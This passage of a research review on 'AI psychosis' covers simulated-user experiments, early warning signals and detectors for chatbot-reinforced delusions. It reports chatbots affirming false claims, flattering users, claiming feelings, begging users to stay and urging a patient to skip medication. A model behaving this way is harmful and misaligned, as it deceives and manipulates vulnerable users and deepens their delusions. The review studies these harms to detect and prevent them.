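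In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) tested five models with a history taken from one simulated conversation. 404 Media reported that the safer models (the newest GPT model and Claude) became more cautious as the chat got longer. Perhaps a simulated user who gets steadily worse gives a chatbot clearer warning signs than a real user who also asks about everyday things like recipes and tax returns. The models and measures also differed, so the two results can't be compared directly.

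### Whether corrections last

A correction that changes only the next reply would do little for someone who chats for weeks. To test how long a correction lasts, Weilnhammer and colleagues took the first reply rated at least 7 in a conversation and replaced it with a safer version. They then let the simulated user and the chatbot continue from both the original reply and the safer one.

One edit lowered ratings in the corrected conversations by about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale over the next five rounds. At the estimated rate of fading, the difference would have disappeared after about 13 rounds, but that rate was not statistically distinguishable from no fading at all.

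Luthra got less lasting results in the November 2026 experiments where models criticized a claim in isolation but went back to affirming it in conversation. He tried telling the model to be honest, telling it that its replies had made the user more confident, and having it assess itself partway through. All three corrections made the model push back, but the pushback faded within a few turns after the simulated user returned to the original subject.

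Weilnhammer and colleagues removed the first seriously concerning reply from the model's input, while Luthra left all the affirming replies in place and added a correction. If a chatbot's earlier endorsements make later ones more likely, as Mehta and colleagues estimated from the donated logs, removing a bad reply should work better than correcting it later. An experiment could test this by deleting the affirming replies from Luthra's conversations and keeping everything else the same.

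A company can rewrite a reply before showing it, as Weilnhammer and colleagues suggest, or delete it later from the chatbot's input. Deleting it might stop the chatbot from building on what it said, but a real user would remember the reply and could bring it up again.

Luthra also tested other explanations for the affirming replies. Neither removing the emotional content from the conversation nor stating the user's seniority had a clear effect, though he tried both on only one model with few conversations.

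### Drift in the model's own answers

A chatbot's answers can shift as a conversation gets longer, even if nobody is trying to mislead it. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) gave seven openly available models the results of 100 coin flips, one at a time, and measured the probability each model assigned to heads on the next flip. After 75 heads in 100 flips, the correct Bayesian answer is about 75%. Small models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often went too far toward 0% or 100%.

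The researchers also gave the models Reddit posts about personal conflicts and asked whether the poster was in the wrong. The models favored the poster more when they had been replying to that person than when they had only read the same evidence. None of the seven models was a leading commercial model, so these effects may be larger or smaller in current chatbots.

*AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which a user kept repeating a false statement, such as that a square has five sides. Seven models affirmed such statements in 0.08% to 12.3% of their replies, and some switched unpredictably between accepting and rejecting the same statement.

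A model that had passed a tipping point would keep accepting the statement, at least until something pushed it back, rather than switch back and forth under constant pressure. But the number of sides of a square is easy to check, and a model might be more consistent about a claim that is hard to check, such as a new theory of physics.

### Whether simulated users change their minds as people do

The models that play users can have the same weaknesses. If a simulated user overreacts to evidence and tends to agree with whatever it reads, it will drift toward the chatbot's view while the chatbot drifts toward the simulated user's. The resulting spiral could come from both models' tendency to agree, in which case we would learn little about people from it. Shimgekar and colleagues acknowledge that such self-reinforcing exchanges may have influenced the trajectories in their study.

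Some experiments script the simulated user's decline. In *AI Induced Psychosis*, Hua (2025) had a language model play nine characters whose mental health was supposed to deteriorate slowly during the conversation. Luthra derived his simulated users from that project. These experiments can show how a chatbot responds to a user who is getting worse, but not whether the chatbot makes the user worse.

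Researchers have mostly checked whether simulated users sound like real people. Shimgekar and colleagues found that their simulated users wrote more like the people they were based on than like other people. Clinicians in Weilnhammer's study rated the conversations' realism 4.15 out of 5 on average. But a simulated user can sound convincing and still change their mind in an unrealistic way. In one of Kirgis's conversations, the simulated user kept typing to ChatGPT while reporting that they had called a crisis line, were riding in an ambulance and had arrived at the hospital.

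The persuasion study by Moore and colleagues compared simulated changes of belief with those of real participants. The researchers tested an ordinary language model playing a participant, with and without a map of related beliefs in its instructions. An example of related beliefs is that someone who thinks short videos reduce attention spans is more likely to think that social media make people stupid.

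They also built a Bayesian simulator, which stores a probability for each belief on the map. It splits every message into separate claims, updates the probabilities they affect, and then has a language model write the reply.

| Target of persuasion | Human-likeness, out of 100 | Average prediction error, in points | Extra movement from mere repetition, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian simulator | 81.3 | 14.3 | −7 |
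| Ordinary model | 64.7 | 14.5 | +8 |
| Ordinary model with the map | 64.2 | 14.5 | +10 |
| People | 80.0 | 15.1 | not tested |

The human-likeness scores favor the Bayesian simulator, which scored about as well as real people. But another language model, GPT-5.4, assigned those scores after reading 50 conversations of each kind. It may have given higher scores to steady, sensible-looking ratings whether or not people behave that way.

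The second column shows how closely each simulator predicted the beliefs of particular people who had discussed one claim. The researchers based the predictions in the last row on the beliefs of other people with similar starting beliefs. The differences are tiny, and Moore and colleagues treat them as a pilot result. A simulator can therefore look much more human without predicting a given person's beliefs noticeably better.

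The last column is the most worrying for research on spirals. The researchers compared GPT-5's arguments with a program that only repeated that the claim was true or that it was false. The ordinary models shifted more in response to the repetition than to the arguments. Nobody ran this comparison on people, but it would be surprising if repetition persuaded them more than arguments did.

The choice of simulator also changed which persuader ranked highest. Among six persuaders, the repeating program came first or second when ordinary models simulated the user, and last with the Bayesian simulator. This is less of a problem for Spiral-Bench and the clinical audit, because they grade the chatbot's replies and not the simulated user's belief, but it would be a serious problem for any claim about how fast users become deluded.

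Simulations could also underestimate the danger. Luthra found that models scrutinized claims more when they came from an AI agent than from a person, so a chatbot that recognizes a simulated user might be more critical than usual. However, Weilnhammer and colleagues found no case in which a chatbot recognized their test. Simulations also leave out effects on users' lives, since real users may lose sleep or stop seeing friends.

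### What a simulated tipping point would prove

In one conversation from the persuasion study, an ordinary model's belief about internet censorship moved from 3% to 92% while the other side only repeated one sentence. GPT-5's arguments had moved it by less than one percentage point. The first conversation probably shows only that this simulator is easily swayed by repetition, although on a chart it would look like a perfect example of an abrupt jump.

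Simulation allows stricter versions of the tests for tipping and hysteresis proposed earlier for people. Researchers could copy a conversation at the moment when the simulated user is 60% sure of a claim, nudge the user's confidence slightly up in some copies and slightly down in others, and continue each copy many times to see whether the two sets diverge. None of the studies described here did this.

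Even if every test succeeded, the results would show only that this pair of programs can reach a tipping point. It would then be essential to repeat the tests with other simulated users. If the tipping point appeared when an ordinary model played the user but not when the Bayesian simulator did, it would probably come from the ordinary model. If it appeared at similar levels of belief with several very different simulators, it would be worth testing on people, using a harmless claim.

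Finding no tipping point would also be informative. If even easily swayed simulators drifted back to their starting belief after a nudge, the chatbot's replies alone would be unlikely to push most people past a tipping point, though someone who hasn't slept for three days might still react differently.

The chatbot's half of the feedback loop is easier to study, because researchers can test the same model that people use. Without simulating a user, they could take a real conversation and rewrite only the user's last message, so that the user sounds 60% sure of a claim in one version and 90% sure in another. The difference in how strongly the chatbot supports the claim would measure the chatbot's contribution to the feedback gain. Kirgis's results are a reason to run this test on the website as well as through the API, and to repeat it after every update.

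## Statistical signs that a tipping point is near

Researchers may be able to spot an approaching tipping point without knowing what causes it. As a system nears certain kinds of tipping point, it takes longer to recover from small disturbances, an effect called *critical slowing down*. In the earlier picture of a ball in a valley, the valley gets shallower before it disappears, so the ball rolls back more slowly after a nudge.

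Suppose a skeptical article lowers a user's confidence in a theory for an evening, and a month later a similar article lowers it for a week. The effects of separate events now overlap, so the user's daily confidence ratings vary more and each rating resembles the one before. An analyst could look for rising variance and rising *autocorrelation* (the correlation between successive readings) without observing the recovery from any single event.

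### Why slow recovery leaves a trace

Let *x* be the distance between a user's log-odds and their usual resting level. If *x* shrinks at a rate *k*, a fraction e^−*k* of any disturbance is left after one unit of time. With new random disturbances arriving all the time,

new *x* = e^−*k* × old *x* + new disturbances.

The new disturbances are unrelated to the old *x*, so the correlation between successive readings is e^−*k*.

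Suppose the disturbances add an amount *D* to the variance per unit of time. The pull toward the resting level shrinks *x* at rate *k*, so it shrinks *x*² at rate 2*k*. The two effects balance when the variance is *D*/(2*k*), so halving *k* doubles the variance.

In the balanced version of the flattery model by Ghosh and colleagues, a small leaning fades at the rate *k* = 2*r* − *a*, where *a* is the feedback gain and *r* is how readily the user wavers. With *r* at 0.5, the threshold is a gain of 1:

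| Gain *a* | Return rate *k* | Time to recover halfway | Correlation between readings | Variance, relative to no gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.61 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 0.82 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 6.9 | 0.90 | 10 |

Just past the threshold, the user in this model becomes only mildly convinced, even though the warning looks excellent. Helmich, Schreuder and colleagues (2024), in *Slow down and be critical before using early warning signals in psychopathology*, classify this kind of change, a pitchfork bifurcation, as gradual.

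The warning also mostly disappears if the user leans slightly one way. For the earlier example of a user who would rest at 40% without a chatbot, raising the gain from 0 to 0.6 lifts the correlation between successive readings only from 0.37 to 0.53, and raising it further lowers the correlation again. At a gain of 2, this user recovers so quickly that successive readings barely correlate (0.03), yet a convincing fake proof could still tip them.

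For the same user, slowing down would be a better sign of approaching recovery than of approaching delusion. If a fake proof has already raised their belief to 84% and the company then lowers the gain from 2 to 1.75, the correlation rises from 0.26 to 0.61 shortly before the false belief collapses.

### The record in people

Nearly all the evidence from individuals concerns mood. Van De Leemput, Wichers and colleagues (2014), in *Critical slowing down as early warning for the onset and termination*, studied 535 people from the general population and 93 with depression. People whose depressive symptoms later changed had higher autocorrelation and variance in their moods than people whose symptoms stayed the same. However, the theory predicts that these measures rise within one person, while this study compared different people, some of whom may simply have moods that linger.

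*Early warning signals in psychopathology* (Schreuder, Hartman and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar comparison in young people who rated their feelings ten times a day for six days. Among the 180 whose depression scores rose over the next year, autocorrelation in feeling down or listless was associated with the symptoms they already had but didn't predict the size of the rise. The only advance signal was autocorrelation in feeling suspicious, which predicted increases in a group of symptoms that includes paranoia. This is the outcome closest to delusions in this research, though most of these young people stayed below the threshold for clinical concern.

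*Critical slowing down as a personalized early warning signal for depression* (Wichers and Groot, 2016) reported the first test of these signs within one person. A 57-year-old man with a history of depression recorded his mental states up to ten times a day for 239 days, 1,474 times in all, while gradually stopping his antidepressant. Neither he nor the researchers knew when the dose would start to fall. His depressive symptoms rose sharply around day 127. Autocorrelation and variance, measured over moving 30-day windows, had both risen before then.

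*Detecting long-lived autodependency changes in a multivariate system via change point detection* points out that the original analysis of this data set relied on a graph to identify the rise in autocorrelation and didn't test whether it was statistically significant. The data also come from one person, who relapsed, so they can't show how often the same rise occurs in people who don't relapse.

The table gives results for rising autocorrelation in moving windows, which Helmich and colleagues collected from larger studies. The ranges come from different analysis settings, and the studies' methods differ too much for exact comparison.

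| People | Ratings | Signal before a shift | Signal without a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 122 young adults at risk | Daily for 183 days | 24–30% | 24–30% |
| 20 adults with bipolar disorder | Five a day for 122 days | 25–36% | 16–25% |
| 41 adults with depression | Five a day for 122 days | 44% | 27% |
| 37 formerly depressed adults | Five a day for 122 days | 37–42% | 6–22% |

Among the young adults, the signal was as common without a shift as before one, so it didn't help predict shifts. It worked best in the last group, people who were stopping antidepressants. *Critical Slowing Down in Momentary Affect as Early Warning Signal*, the paper on that group, reports that people whose depression returned had more than three times as many significant signals as those who stayed well. But across all its checks, signals preceded only 32.9% of recurrences.

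The bipolar study shows that warning signals can look more reliable than they are. *Anticipating manic and depressive transitions in patients with bipolar disorder* (Bos, Schreuder and colleagues, 2022) tracked 17 feelings and symptoms, and before each of the 15 shifts, at least one of them gave a signal. But patients who had no shift showed rising autocorrelation in an average of 4.3 of the 17, compared with 4.5 before depressive shifts and 5.6 before manic ones. A signal raised the estimated chance of a manic shift from 32% to 48%, and of a depressive one from 36% to 46%. In patients who had two shifts, the signals before the first often didn't recur before the second.

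Findings differ on whether autocorrelation or variance is the more reliable sign. Bos and colleagues found autocorrelation more reliable. In the study of people stopping antidepressants, the trend in variance differed significantly between those who relapsed and those who didn't, but the trend in autocorrelation did not.

A much simpler warning sign, which doesn't rely on tipping-point theory, may work better. In *Real-time monitoring of increases in restlessness to assess idiographic risk of recurrence*, Smit and Snippe (2023) followed 41 people who were stopping antidepressants and looked only for a rise in each person's restlessness above their own normal level. They detected a rise in 68.3% of those whose symptoms returned and 26.3% of those whose symptoms didn't.

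Even a signal that correctly predicts a change might not indicate what kind of change is coming. *A complex systems approach to the study of change in psychotherapy* cites studies of depression in which larger fluctuations preceded both sudden improvements and sudden setbacks.

Results from other fields give little reason to rely on these signals. According to Helmich and colleagues, an analysis of 126 ecosystems found them before only 13% of shifts. A November 2026 paper on beekeeping is titled *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*.

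### Opinions and conversations

Few studies have tested these warning signals on opinions. *Critical Transitions in Public Opinion* (Chung, Chew and Lai, 2016) analyzed American presidential elections from 1980 to 2012 and detected one irreversible shift in party support, in 1991, along with signs of slowing down. One shift found in hindsight isn't enough to estimate a false-alarm rate, and an electorate can slow down for reasons unrelated to how one person changes their mind. *Spatial early warning signals of social and epidemiological tipping points* (Phillips, Anand and Bauch, 2020) tested several signals for opinions about vaccines, but only in a simulated network.

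No published study appears to have applied these tests to chatbot conversations. The nearest is *Phase Transitions in Affective Meaning Divergence*, which examined 652 discussions between Wikipedia editors, 389 that ended in a personal attack and 263 that stayed civil. The study used moving windows of five turns to measure, among other things, how much the two speakers' vocabulary differed and how often they made conciliatory remarks.

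The theory predicts that variance rises before the break. Variance trends clearly separated conversations that led to an attack from civil ones in three measures, but in all three, variance fell in both groups, and it fell faster before an attack. The paper's explanation is that variance peaks earlier and then drops as the conversation settles into its new state. That is possible, but a theory that can explain both a rise and a fall is hard to refute. The autocorrelation of the vocabulary measure did match the prediction, rising before attacks and falling in civil discussions.

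The practical value was small. Given the first 60% of two discussions, only one of which led to an attack, a program using the slowing-down measures could identify that one about 63% of the time, compared with 55% without the measures and 50% for guessing. The signals were even weaker in 1,169 Reddit discussions. Arguments between strangers also differ greatly from conversations in which a user and a chatbot increasingly agree.

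### How the signs fail

*Ruelle--Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026) points out that slowing down can't warn of noise-induced tipping, such as a shift after one large shock, because the original state stays stable throughout. If a single striking reply changes a user's belief in an evening, for example, there may have been no slowing down to detect. *Beyond Critical Slowing Down* (2026) distinguishes how quickly a system recovers within its current state from how close it is to escaping that state.

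The warning signs also need conditions to change slowly compared with the user's recovery. If the gain in the flattery model rises evenly from 0 to 1 over 100 readings, it takes ten readings to go from 0.9 to 1. At a gain of 0.9, a single disturbance takes about ten readings to fade to a third of its size, so the strongest part of the signal hardly has time to appear. If an overnight software update took the gain from 0.5 to 3, there would be no gradual approach to the tipping point to measure.

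Uneven spacing between readings can hide the warning signal or create a false one. Readings taken *d* units of time apart have a correlation of e^−*kd*, where *k* is the recovery rate. A user close to the threshold, with *k* at 0.1, who gives a rating every ten units has a correlation of 0.37, the same as an unaffected user, with *k* at 1, who gives one every unit. False alarms are the worse error for monitoring. People in spirals often write more and more, but so do people with a new hobby. If an unaffected user starts to write ten times as often, the correlation between successive messages rises from 0.37 to 0.90 even though their recovery rate has not changed.

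A gradual trend can produce the same effect. Suppose a user's ratings scatter independently around a steadily rising line. If the line rises over the window by about three and a half times the standard deviation of the scatter, successive ratings correlate at about 0.5 with no slowing down. Researchers therefore subtract the trend first, but Bos and colleagues found that which feelings gave signals often depended on the method of subtraction.

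The chatbot could also create a false signal. *Ruelle–Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* lists correlated noise that changes over time as a source of spurious slowing. A chatbot's replies already tend to resemble its earlier ones. If a new memory feature makes them more consistent from day to day, they will push the user in more similar ways, and the user's ratings will also become more alike, even if *k* is constant.

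Beliefs may also have no resting level to return to. The ideal reasoner in the Chandra model never forgets evidence, so their log-odds wander with nothing pulling them back. Successive readings would correlate at close to 1 throughout the conversation, even with an impartial chatbot, where there is no tipping point.

Labeling each message only by whether it endorses a claim loses most of the signal. Suppose a user's belief fluctuates mostly between 43% and 57%, and each message endorses the claim with that probability. The labels on successive messages will have a correlation of at most about 0.02, however slowly the belief moves. Distinguishing that from zero would take roughly 20,000 messages. The variance of the labels doesn't help either, because it depends only on the share of messages that endorse the claim and rises automatically as that share goes from 10% to 50%.

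*Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) warns that a trend may fit the data very well over a long period and still not continue to a tipping point. For example, the gain might rise to 0.6 and stop there, short of the threshold. The paper also describes linked systems in which the first shows warning signs before it tips, but the second, which the first causes to tip, shows none. A chatbot's text and a user's belief could be such a pair, with warning signs only in the text.

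Researchers had valued early warning signals because they seemed to work without a model of the system. *Anticipating critical transitions in psychological systems using early warning signals* (Dablander, Pichler and colleagues, 2022) argues that, in psychology, whether the signals appear depends strongly on the system's details, and that they are very sensitive to noise.

### How many readings a test needs

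The number of readings needed depends on how early the warning has to come. With *n* successive readings, an estimated correlation *ρ* has a standard error of about √((1 − *ρ*²)/*n*). The estimates below assume a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change between two periods.

Telling a gain of 0.9 from no gain takes about 30 ratings in each period, but a user with a gain of 0.9 is already close to the threshold. Detecting a gain of 0.5, halfway to the threshold, takes about 200 ratings in each period, or 400 in total. At five ratings a day, collecting them would take 80 days, whereas Allan Brooks's whole spiral lasted about three weeks. The calculation assumes evenly spaced ratings, a constant gain within each period and a single test, so a real application would need more ratings.

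The published windows are short by this standard. With a window of 70 readings, as in the bipolar study, a correlation of 0.37 can be estimated to within about 0.22. Variance becomes harder to measure near the threshold, where it matters most, because neighboring readings there are highly correlated. At a correlation of 0.90, 50 readings contain about as much information about the variance as five independent ones.

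The 19 users in the main collection of donated chat logs wrote an average of about 9,500 messages each, though a few people wrote most of them. But half of the conversations are very short, and eight of the logs have no dates. At the error rates given earlier for delusion labels, labeling errors would also roughly halve the measured correlation. The number of readings needed per period would then rise from 200 to more than 1,000, even if each label otherwise tracked the belief as well as a rating would.

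Brooks sent more than 5,000 messages, so even that is possible for the heaviest users. The larger obstacle is that many messages reveal nothing about the belief. A short daily rating of one claim would be more useful than thousands of such messages, but it would produce too few ratings for this kind of test if someone's belief changed within a month.

### Measuring recovery after a challenge

Researchers could cause a small disturbance and time the recovery, instead of inferring slow recovery from random fluctuations. *A network perspective on suicidal behavior* mentions such experiments and the analysis of natural fluctuations as two ways to detect a loss of resilience.

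A user would rate their belief in a claim, read a mild challenge such as "What result would show that this is wrong?", then rate the claim again immediately afterwards and the next day. Suppose the challenge lowers the user's belief from 70% to 60%, and it recovers to 65% a day later. The gap from the original rating has then shrunk from 0.44 to 0.23 in log-odds, so the recovery rate *k* is ln(0.44/0.23), or about 0.66 per day. If a similar challenge a month later causes the same initial drop but belief recovers only to 61% the next day, *k* has fallen to about 0.10 per day.

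The difference between 65% and 61% is smaller than the everyday variation in many people's ratings. If ratings scatter by five points, researchers would need about 25 challenges in each period to detect the difference reliably. By then the user would probably have grown tired of the questions, prepared an answer or changed their mind. Several ratings after each challenge would help, but they would also remind the user of the challenge.

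The result is also ambiguous. Someone whose belief stays lower after a good counterargument may have learned something, which is healthier than returning to the old belief. Rapid recovery isn't reassuring either. In the balanced flattery model at a gain of 3, a user whose false belief has settled at 94.5% recovers more than five times as fast as a user with no chatbot, because that belief is so stable. Researchers would have to interpret *k* alongside the level of the belief and the same person's response to challenges about an unrelated claim.

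Recovery may also depend on whether the user talks to the chatbot during it. ChatGPT answered Brooks's doubts within seconds, so his recovery would have reflected its replies as well as his own thinking. Researchers could isolate the chatbot's effect by randomly assigning some challenges to days without it. In the flattery model, *k* would be 2*r* on those days and 2*r* − *a* on the others, and the difference, *a*, would be the feedback gain.

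The ethical problems are greatest for the people the test is meant to help. A challenge could distress someone who has built their life around a belief, and Redlawsk's election experiment suggests that a little contradiction may strengthen an opinion. Asking for consent makes the challenge less of a surprise, but a company that secretly challenged users to see how they reacted would be experimenting on people who might be ill. Researchers would also need to decide beforehand what to do when someone's recovery slowed, since this could well be a false alarm.

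Researchers could avoid some of these problems by studying challenges that users raise themselves. Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and researchers could count how many messages passed after each request before he endorsed the theory again. But he may have asked most often when he was already losing confidence. Longer gaps late in the log could then reflect stronger doubts rather than a slower rate of recovery.

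## Which features of a conversation could serve as warnings

Tests for slowing recovery need hundreds of ratings, but a relative or a company can notice simpler things, such as a user who writes all night or a chatbot that claims to have feelings. A feature like this is an early warning only if it changes before the harmful shift, which here means an odd idea becoming a firm false belief. Researchers have rarely checked this because they seldom know when the shift happened. The table sorts the main candidates by what they track.

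| Tracks | Feature | Timing in the evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| User's words | Certainty | Accompanies the shift, almost by definition |
| | Sense of mission | Accompanies or follows it |
| | Secrecy | Followed it in one case |
| | Withdrawal from others | Early in one case; elsewhere listed as a result |
| Chatbot's words | Grand significance | Came first in one well-documented case |
| | Claims of sentience | Often follow the user's own remarks |
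| | Affection | Often follows the user's own remarks |
| | Repetition of its own claims | Accompanies the shift and may prolong it |
| Use | Length of conversation | Precedes worse replies; unknown for beliefs |
| | Hours of use | Before the crisis in one case, after onset in another |
| | Night sessions | Unknown |

### What the user writes

A user's stated certainty is the most direct evidence of belief in a chat log, so a rise in certainty measures the shift rather than predicting it. Such a rise could still warn of later actions, such as quitting a job to work on a theory.

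Talk of a mission also tends to come late. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who already believed that coded messages online were guiding a "mission" when he entered a program for first-episode psychosis. After six weeks of medication, he had improved only slightly. His parents reported that he was growing more secretive, and he was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot he called Noah. Its replies supported his belief that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses. In this case, the secrecy and heavy chatbot use followed the delusion, though they may have kept it going. He had withdrawn from other people earlier, but he had a history of social anxiety.

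A user's sense of having a mission would be an unreliable warning sign even if it appeared early, because Moore and colleagues noted users feeling a need to alert the media, security agencies or scientific institutions in only 2 of the 19 donated logs.

A chatbot company has a user's messages but can't easily tell from them what the user is hiding from family. The literature review *The Parallel Consultation* reports that some patients tell their doctors they use a chatbot but not what they told it. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas therefore suggest asking patients about daily hours of use, secrecy and reliance on the chatbot for emotional support. These are sensible questions for a clinic, but a single patient isn't enough to show how well the answers predict anything.

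Social withdrawal could be a cause, a symptom or a result. An entry in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a review of cases and commentaries, lists it among the possible harms of immersive chatbot use. According to the same entry, nobody had systematically measured how intensive the use was.

### What the chatbot writes

Of the possible warning signs, praise for the user's ideas has the best evidence of appearing before the user's beliefs shift. ChatGPT's replies to Allan Brooks turned flattering on the first day, before he was convinced of his theory. But this is one case, and human raters barely agree on which replies attribute grand significance to a user.

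Chatbots often claim sentience or express affection after a user treats them as people. In the donated logs, a chatbot was 2.3 times as likely as usual to claim sentience within three messages after a user did this, and 1.5 times as likely to express romantic interest. All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point, so an alarm based on this would have flagged all of them. But nobody knows how many unharmed users it would also have flagged.

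A revised version of the analysis by Mehta and colleagues strengthens the evidence that chatbots follow users in endorsing delusions. In the new estimates, a user's endorsement of a delusion adds about 1.25 to the log-odds that the chatbot's next reply will endorse one, while a chatbot's endorsement adds 0.53 to the log-odds that the user's next message will. The earlier version's estimate of the user's effect on the chatbot was very uncertain. The chatbot's influence on its own later replies still lasts longest, so a run of delusional replies may be a better sign that a delusion is persisting than that one is about to start.

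### How people use it

One experiment gives some support for treating a conversation's length as an early warning. When Moore and colleagues included more of a real conversation in GPT-5.4's input, its replies became more delusional. Because the researchers set the length, the delusional replies can't have caused it. But the experiment shows only how a longer history affects the chatbot's replies, which may or may not affect what the user believes.

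The timing of heavy use differs between case reports. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at an emergency department with grandiose delusions after a week of total insomnia. Her parents had found thousands of chatbot messages, the first from three months earlier. The chatbot had falsely assured her that a romantic interest returned her feelings and suggested that she had supernatural powers. Her heavy use came before the crisis, while the 19-year-old's came after his illness began. But she also had a fever and fluctuating confusion, and her doctors investigated possible physical causes.

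Night sessions are easy for a company to detect, since every message has a timestamp. OpenAI planned to look for a related sign, users who say they feel invincible after losing sleep, according to THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025). Sleeplessness can trigger mania but is also one of its symptoms, so a burst of messages at 4 a.m. may mean that an episode has already begun. If the episode has another cause, there may be very little time to spot warning signs in the chat. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man whose behavior had been escalating for only a week when he reached the hospital. No published study appears to have compared message times with dated ratings of a belief.

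Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) found no significant differences in past hospital stays, medication or suicide attempts between patients with AI psychosis and those with neutral chatbot use. Their paper, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, is the published version of the Vanderbilt study. Sixteen of the 28 patients with AI psychosis had been in a psychiatric hospital before, compared with 14 of the 17 neutral users. These groups are small, and all the patients had a psychotic disorder, so medical history might still help identify users at risk in the general population.

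### Eight risk factors in chatbot replies

*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, November 2026), the largest study of warning features so far, presents a detector for eight kinds of behavior, all by the chatbot rather than the user. In four of them, the chatbot claims to have consciousness, a human life history, a physical body or emotions. In the other four, it asks the user to stay for its own sake, presents itself as better than human company, promises unconditional agreement, or helps invade someone else's privacy.

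The detector screens every reply with a classifier that takes little compute, then uses a language model to check only the suspicious ones. It flags a reply only if the language model confirms the classifier's result. On human-labeled replies, 86% of the flags were correct and the detector found 76% of the real instances, averaged over the eight factors.

The researchers ran it on 6,237 chatbot replies in 705 conversations from DelusionEval, the collection of short excerpts from the donated logs. It flagged 14.9% of these replies, compared with 1.5% of about 10,000 replies in a random sample of ordinary conversations with older OpenAI models.

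The flags also clustered. When a reply had one factor, the next reply was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as an average reply to have the same factor, with the smallest increase for claims of emotion and the largest for requests to stay. When one factor was present, others were 3.6 to 15.3 times as likely to appear in the same reply. Akpinar and colleagues left privacy violations out of this analysis because the detector found too few.

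### Why repetition may be more informative

A single flag means little in a long conversation. If 1.5% of replies in a harmless chat are flagged at random, a chat with 100 replies has a 78% chance of at least one flag, but only about a 2% chance of two in a row. If 14.9% of replies in a worrying chat of the same length are flagged at random, the chance of two in a row is about 85%. Waiting for two flags in a row would therefore remove nearly all the false alarms and still catch most of the worrying conversations.

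Finding several warning signs in the same reply can also help. One flagged reply from the ordinary conversations, "What a pity and a great sorrow for me", could be just a figure of speech. A reply in which the chatbot claims to feel sorrow and also begs the user not to leave is harder to dismiss.

But the calculation assumes that flags in harmless chats are scattered at random, and they may not be. A child who asks for a story told by a talking dog could set off twenty flags in a row. Akpinar and colleagues measured clustering only in the conversations linked to delusions. If flags cluster just as much in bedtime stories and role-play, waiting for a second flag helps much less.

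The clustering doesn't show escalation either. Suppose a factor appears at random in half the replies of one in ten conversations and never in the others. It appears in 5% of replies overall but in 50% of those that follow a reply containing it, a tenfold increase, even though no reply influences the next and no conversation gets worse. Moore's team chose the DelusionEval excerpts because they showed particular behaviors, so differences like this between conversations are almost certain.

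Some of the overlap between these features comes from their definitions. A chatbot that asks a user to stay because it would be lonely is also claiming an emotion, and "I want to keep existing" could count as both a claim of consciousness and a personal desire.

The study doesn't yet show that any of these patterns predict harm. The excerpts contain about nine chatbot replies on average, far too few to follow a belief over weeks, and the researchers didn't measure what users believed. They acknowledge that finding out which patterns predict harm would require following users over time and assessing them independently.

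### A fair test of a warning

A test of detectors has to fix the false-alarm rate first, because a detector can catch every case by flagging everyone. Researchers might allow one false alarm per 1,000 unaffected users per month, then measure what share of real cases each detector catches at that rate. The unaffected users should include people who chat as much as affected users do, such as novelists and enthusiasts with a new hobby. Otherwise the detector might only pick out heavy use. Moore and colleagues have asked companies to share this kind of borderline case, in which worrying use led to no reported harm.

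The test also needs a turning point that someone has dated without looking at the features being tested. This could be the first weekly rating above 90%, or the day a user first spent money because of the belief. A hospital admission is easier to date but usually comes much later, so using it would make any detector's alarm look early. The researchers would then run the detector for each day, using only the messages up to that day, and count how many days before the turning point it raised an alarm. Brooks contacted security agencies nine days after his first question about pi, so a detector that needed two weeks of messages would have been too late for him.

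Finally, researchers must test the detector on users whose messages were not used to build it. Two people wrote nearly half of the messages in the donated logs, so if researchers divided the messages at random, a detector could score well by learning the name of one man's theory. The detector should also beat a very simple rule, such as flagging anyone who doubles their number of messages in a week.

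Nineteen users aren't enough for such a test. If a detector caught 15 of them, its true success rate could be from about 54% to 94%. To show that fewer than one in 1,000 unaffected users gets a false alarm, a study would need to test about 3,000 of them and find no false alarms.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even a detector that passed this test might be wrong about most of the people it flagged, because so few users appear to be affected. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which appears to be the newest company estimate, puts possible signs of psychosis or mania at 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages.

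Suppose a detector flags 90% of affected users (its sensitivity) and leaves 99% of other users alone (its specificity). Among a million users, 700 are affected and the detector finds 630 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,300, which is 9,993 people. Only 630 of its 10,623 flags, or about 6%, are correct.

| Specificity | Affected users flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are right |
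|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 630 | 9,993 | 6% |
| 99.9% | 630 | 999 | 39% |
| 99.99% | 630 | 100 | 86% |

With 800 million weekly users, the false-alarm rate in the first row would produce about 8 million false alarms a week. If errors were independent from week to week, an unaffected user would have a 41% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. In practice, the same people would probably be flagged repeatedly, so fewer users would be affected, but each would get more false alarms. Judging single messages is harder still, because if the problem appeared in 0.01% of messages, fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct.

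A second check helps a lot if its errors are unrelated to the first check's. Running an equally accurate second detector on the 10,623 flagged users would leave 567 affected users and about 100 others, so 85% of the remaining flags would be right. But both detectors would probably wrongly flag convincing role-play.

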